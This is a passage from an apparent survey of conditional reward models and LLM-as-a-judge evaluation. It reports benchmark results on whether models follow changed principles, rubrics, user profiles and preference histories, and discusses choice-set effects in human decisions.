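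Three ordinary reward models, which give each reply a single score, ranked between 63.0% and 71.4% of the pairs correctly. GPT-4.1 reached 82.5%, slightly more than RewardAnything, but it was also one of the four models that produced the reference rankings. When Yu and colleagues removed the principles from both training and testing, RewardAnything's accuracy fell from 81.9% to 67.4%. The drop shows that the principle matters, but 67.4% is still well above chance. Many replies are better than the alternatives under most principles, so a model can score fairly well on RABench with one fixed ranking, but not on the RPR items.

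The same problem affects PrincipleBench, which *RLBFF* (2025) introduced. It has 487 pairs in which one reply satisfies a principle and the other doesn't. The principles concern faults such as incorrect information, repetition and awkward phrasing, which readers dislike in almost any circumstances. *Multi-Crit* (2025) comes closer to testing reversals. Its annotators compared each pair of replies to an image and a question several times, using a different criterion each time. The benchmark measures whether a model can switch criteria and detect when they conflict.

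Written principles also have practical benefits. The hardest part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, compares short correct replies with detailed wrong ones. Given a principle that put accuracy before style and length, RewardAnything chose the correct reply 84.4% of the time, while the ordinary reward models reached at most 56.1%. Yu and colleagues then used RewardAnything to train a chatbot with 2,000 prompts, a single principle about refusing harmful requests gently, and no new human comparisons. Afterwards, the chatbot refused slightly fewer safe requests.

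### Judges and their rubrics

Developers often have a language model judge a reply against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's verdict changes when the criterion does. For each of 1,000 health conversations, they kept the replies fixed and had a language model reverse one criterion. The judge changed its verdict as intended for only 16.8% of the replies from one chatbot and 32.2% of those from another.

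Some of these failures may be correct verdicts. A reply that mentions no dose meets neither the criterion "gives the right dose" nor "gives a wrong dose", so a good judge would reject it both times. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand but didn't show that each was an exact negation. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and dates from 2024. When the researchers kept the criterion and replaced a reply written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the judge changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 cases, so it seems to have had trouble applying criteria at all, not just noticing that they had changed.

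Newer judges respond more to their instructions. Weng, Feng and Xie (*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, 2026) gave judges a safety policy and a record of what an AI agent had done. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the judge, and almost all the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe", as they should be. These percentages are not success rates, because many actions are safe under both policies or unsafe under both, so their verdicts should not change. Cases where people's labels depended on how strict the standard was made up half of the sample but only about 10% of the benchmark.

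The judges also reacted to changes that shouldn't matter. Weng and colleagues reworded the policies without changing their meaning, for example by moving the exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the versions were equivalent. The rewrites changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than repeating the identical prompt. Weng and colleagues say the judges responded about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones, but in their figures the response to the change of policy is much larger. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge they tested, changed no more verdicts under the rewrites than when the prompt was repeated, but 31% of the changes it did make were on clear cases where the policy's meaning had stayed the same.

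*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) makes the same comparison for a reward model that reasons before it chooses. In 398 pairs, changing one criterion shifted the log-odds towards the intended reply by 4.58 on average, enough to turn even odds into about 98 to 1. Rewording the criterion without changing its meaning had a much smaller effect. We can't infer from the average how often the preferred reply changed, because some pairs may not have shifted.

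Judges can also misread the numbers in a rubric. If 5 means excellent and 1 means poor, one can renumber the levels so that 1 means excellent, then convert the judge's scores back. The converted scores should match the original ones apart from random variation. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reports that, across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully unaffected by the renumbering. A judge may therefore score partly by what a high number usually means rather than by what it means in the rubric.

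In other cases, a judge applies a common rule instead of the stated one. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes a judge that rewarded a reply in English because the user had written in English, although the rubric required something else. One would expect this error from a model whose training data seldom included exceptions to the common rule.

### When the condition is a person

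A reward model can also take a description of a user as its condition. Pitis and colleagues wrote five user profiles with GPT-4 Turbo and had the same model choose between the RPR replies as each user would. Mistral CARM predicted 52.8% of these choices without a profile and 80.3% with it. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from the user's earlier choices instead, Mistral CARM predicted 63.7% with two choices to infer from, 69.6% with eight and 76.2% with 32. The users were simulated, and real people's preferences may be less consistent.

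Instead of a profile, many systems put the user's earlier comparisons in the prompt, marking which reply the user chose. In *Using Context Is Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested such reward models by swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels. The swapped history describes someone with the opposite tastes, yet on average only 14.05% of initially correct predictions changed.

The models made some use of the history. On one dataset, adding it raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48.4% to 97.1%. On new comparisons, accuracy was only 53.3%, against 49.9% for a model without the history. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as recognizing a user by the questions in the history. A model that did this could predict the choices of users it had seen in training, but would do no better than chance with new users because it would not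 have learned how the history relates to their preferences.

Their remedy writes the user's choices into a small part of the model's weights. Each earlier comparison changes those weights by

η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ,

where k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected replies, v is a direction associated with high reward and η sets the size of the step. Swapping the labels swaps k⁺ and k⁻, so the change has the same size and the opposite sign. In the simplified model that Wang and colleagues analyse, the effect on the lead of one new reply over another also changes sign.

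This doesn't guarantee a reversal, because the model already scores one response higher without any history. If that lead is 0.2 and the history adds 1 with the original labels and subtracts 1 with the swapped ones, the totals are 1.2 and −0.8, so the ranking reverses. If the history adds or subtracts only 0.1, the totals are 0.3 and 0.1, and the ranking stays the same. In the experiments, swapping the labels changed 77.81% of the predictions. Accuracy rose to 75.4% on new comparisons in the same dataset, but was only 64.0% and 61.3% on two other datasets. The tests used very small models, with about half a billion and one billion parameters, so larger models might use the history better without this remedy.

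Labels may also contain too little information for a model that only reads them in its prompt. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that such labels are not enough for a model to adapt to preferences unlike those in its training data. In its experiments, adding people's response times solved the problem.

Following a user's preference can be wrong too. Someone who usually wants wine with dinner may not want it when she has to drive home, even though her taste hasn't changed. *PairPref* (2026) tests chatbots on pairs of situations with the same stored preference and the same request, where the preference should guide the reply in only one. A chatbot that always or never applies the preference gets one situation in each pair wrong.

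### Reversals caused by the other options

In all these tests, the condition is something about the user, the task or the standard of judgment. People's choices can also reverse when the set of available options changes. Li and Zhao (2023), in *Pacos*, asked 647 people to choose a seller for the same product in each of two online markets. The sellers differed in price and reputation, and two of them appeared in both markets:

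| Market | Chose seller 3 | Chose seller 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 40% |
| Second | 25% | 53% |

The standard model of such choices gives each seller one score and makes the chance of choosing a seller proportional to e raised to that score. The ratio between the shares of sellers 3 and 4 should then be the same in every market. It was 1.13 in the first market and 0.47 in the second, so no single set of scores fits both markets.

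Li and Zhao attribute such reversals to three causes. The other sellers can change how much weight buyers give to price and reputation. They can also make a seller look better or worse by comparison, as when a slightly inferior "decoy" makes its neighbour more attractive. Finally, some buyers favour certain positions on the page. The score for seller s in market S therefore has three parts:

U(s | S) = β(S) · s + C(s | S) + α(position of s).

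Here β(S) contains the weights for price and reputation, C is the effect of comparison with the other sellers, and α is the value of each position.

The percentages don't prove that any buyer changed her ranking of the sellers. If the second market replaced some of the other sellers, 13% of the buyers might have moved to seller 4 because their favourite had gone, and 20% might have left seller 3 for a newcomer they liked better.

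The soup-and-wine diner ranks dinners by what is in them, not by what else is on the menu, so one number per dinner is enough to represent her preferences. Representing a buyer whose ranking of sellers depends on the market takes a number for each combination of seller and market.

A reward model that scores each reply separately can't reproduce effects of this kind, even if it receives the right context, but a model that receives several replies together can, even if its designers don't want it to. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to choose between replies on behalf of 20 simulated users, but had to discard four of the profiles because swapping the order of the replies changed more than a fifth of the choices. RewardAnything takes in a whole list of replies before it scores them, so a reply's score may depend on what else is in the list. That dependence could help predict what shoppers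 will buy, but it would be a fault in a model meant to judge every reply by the same standard.
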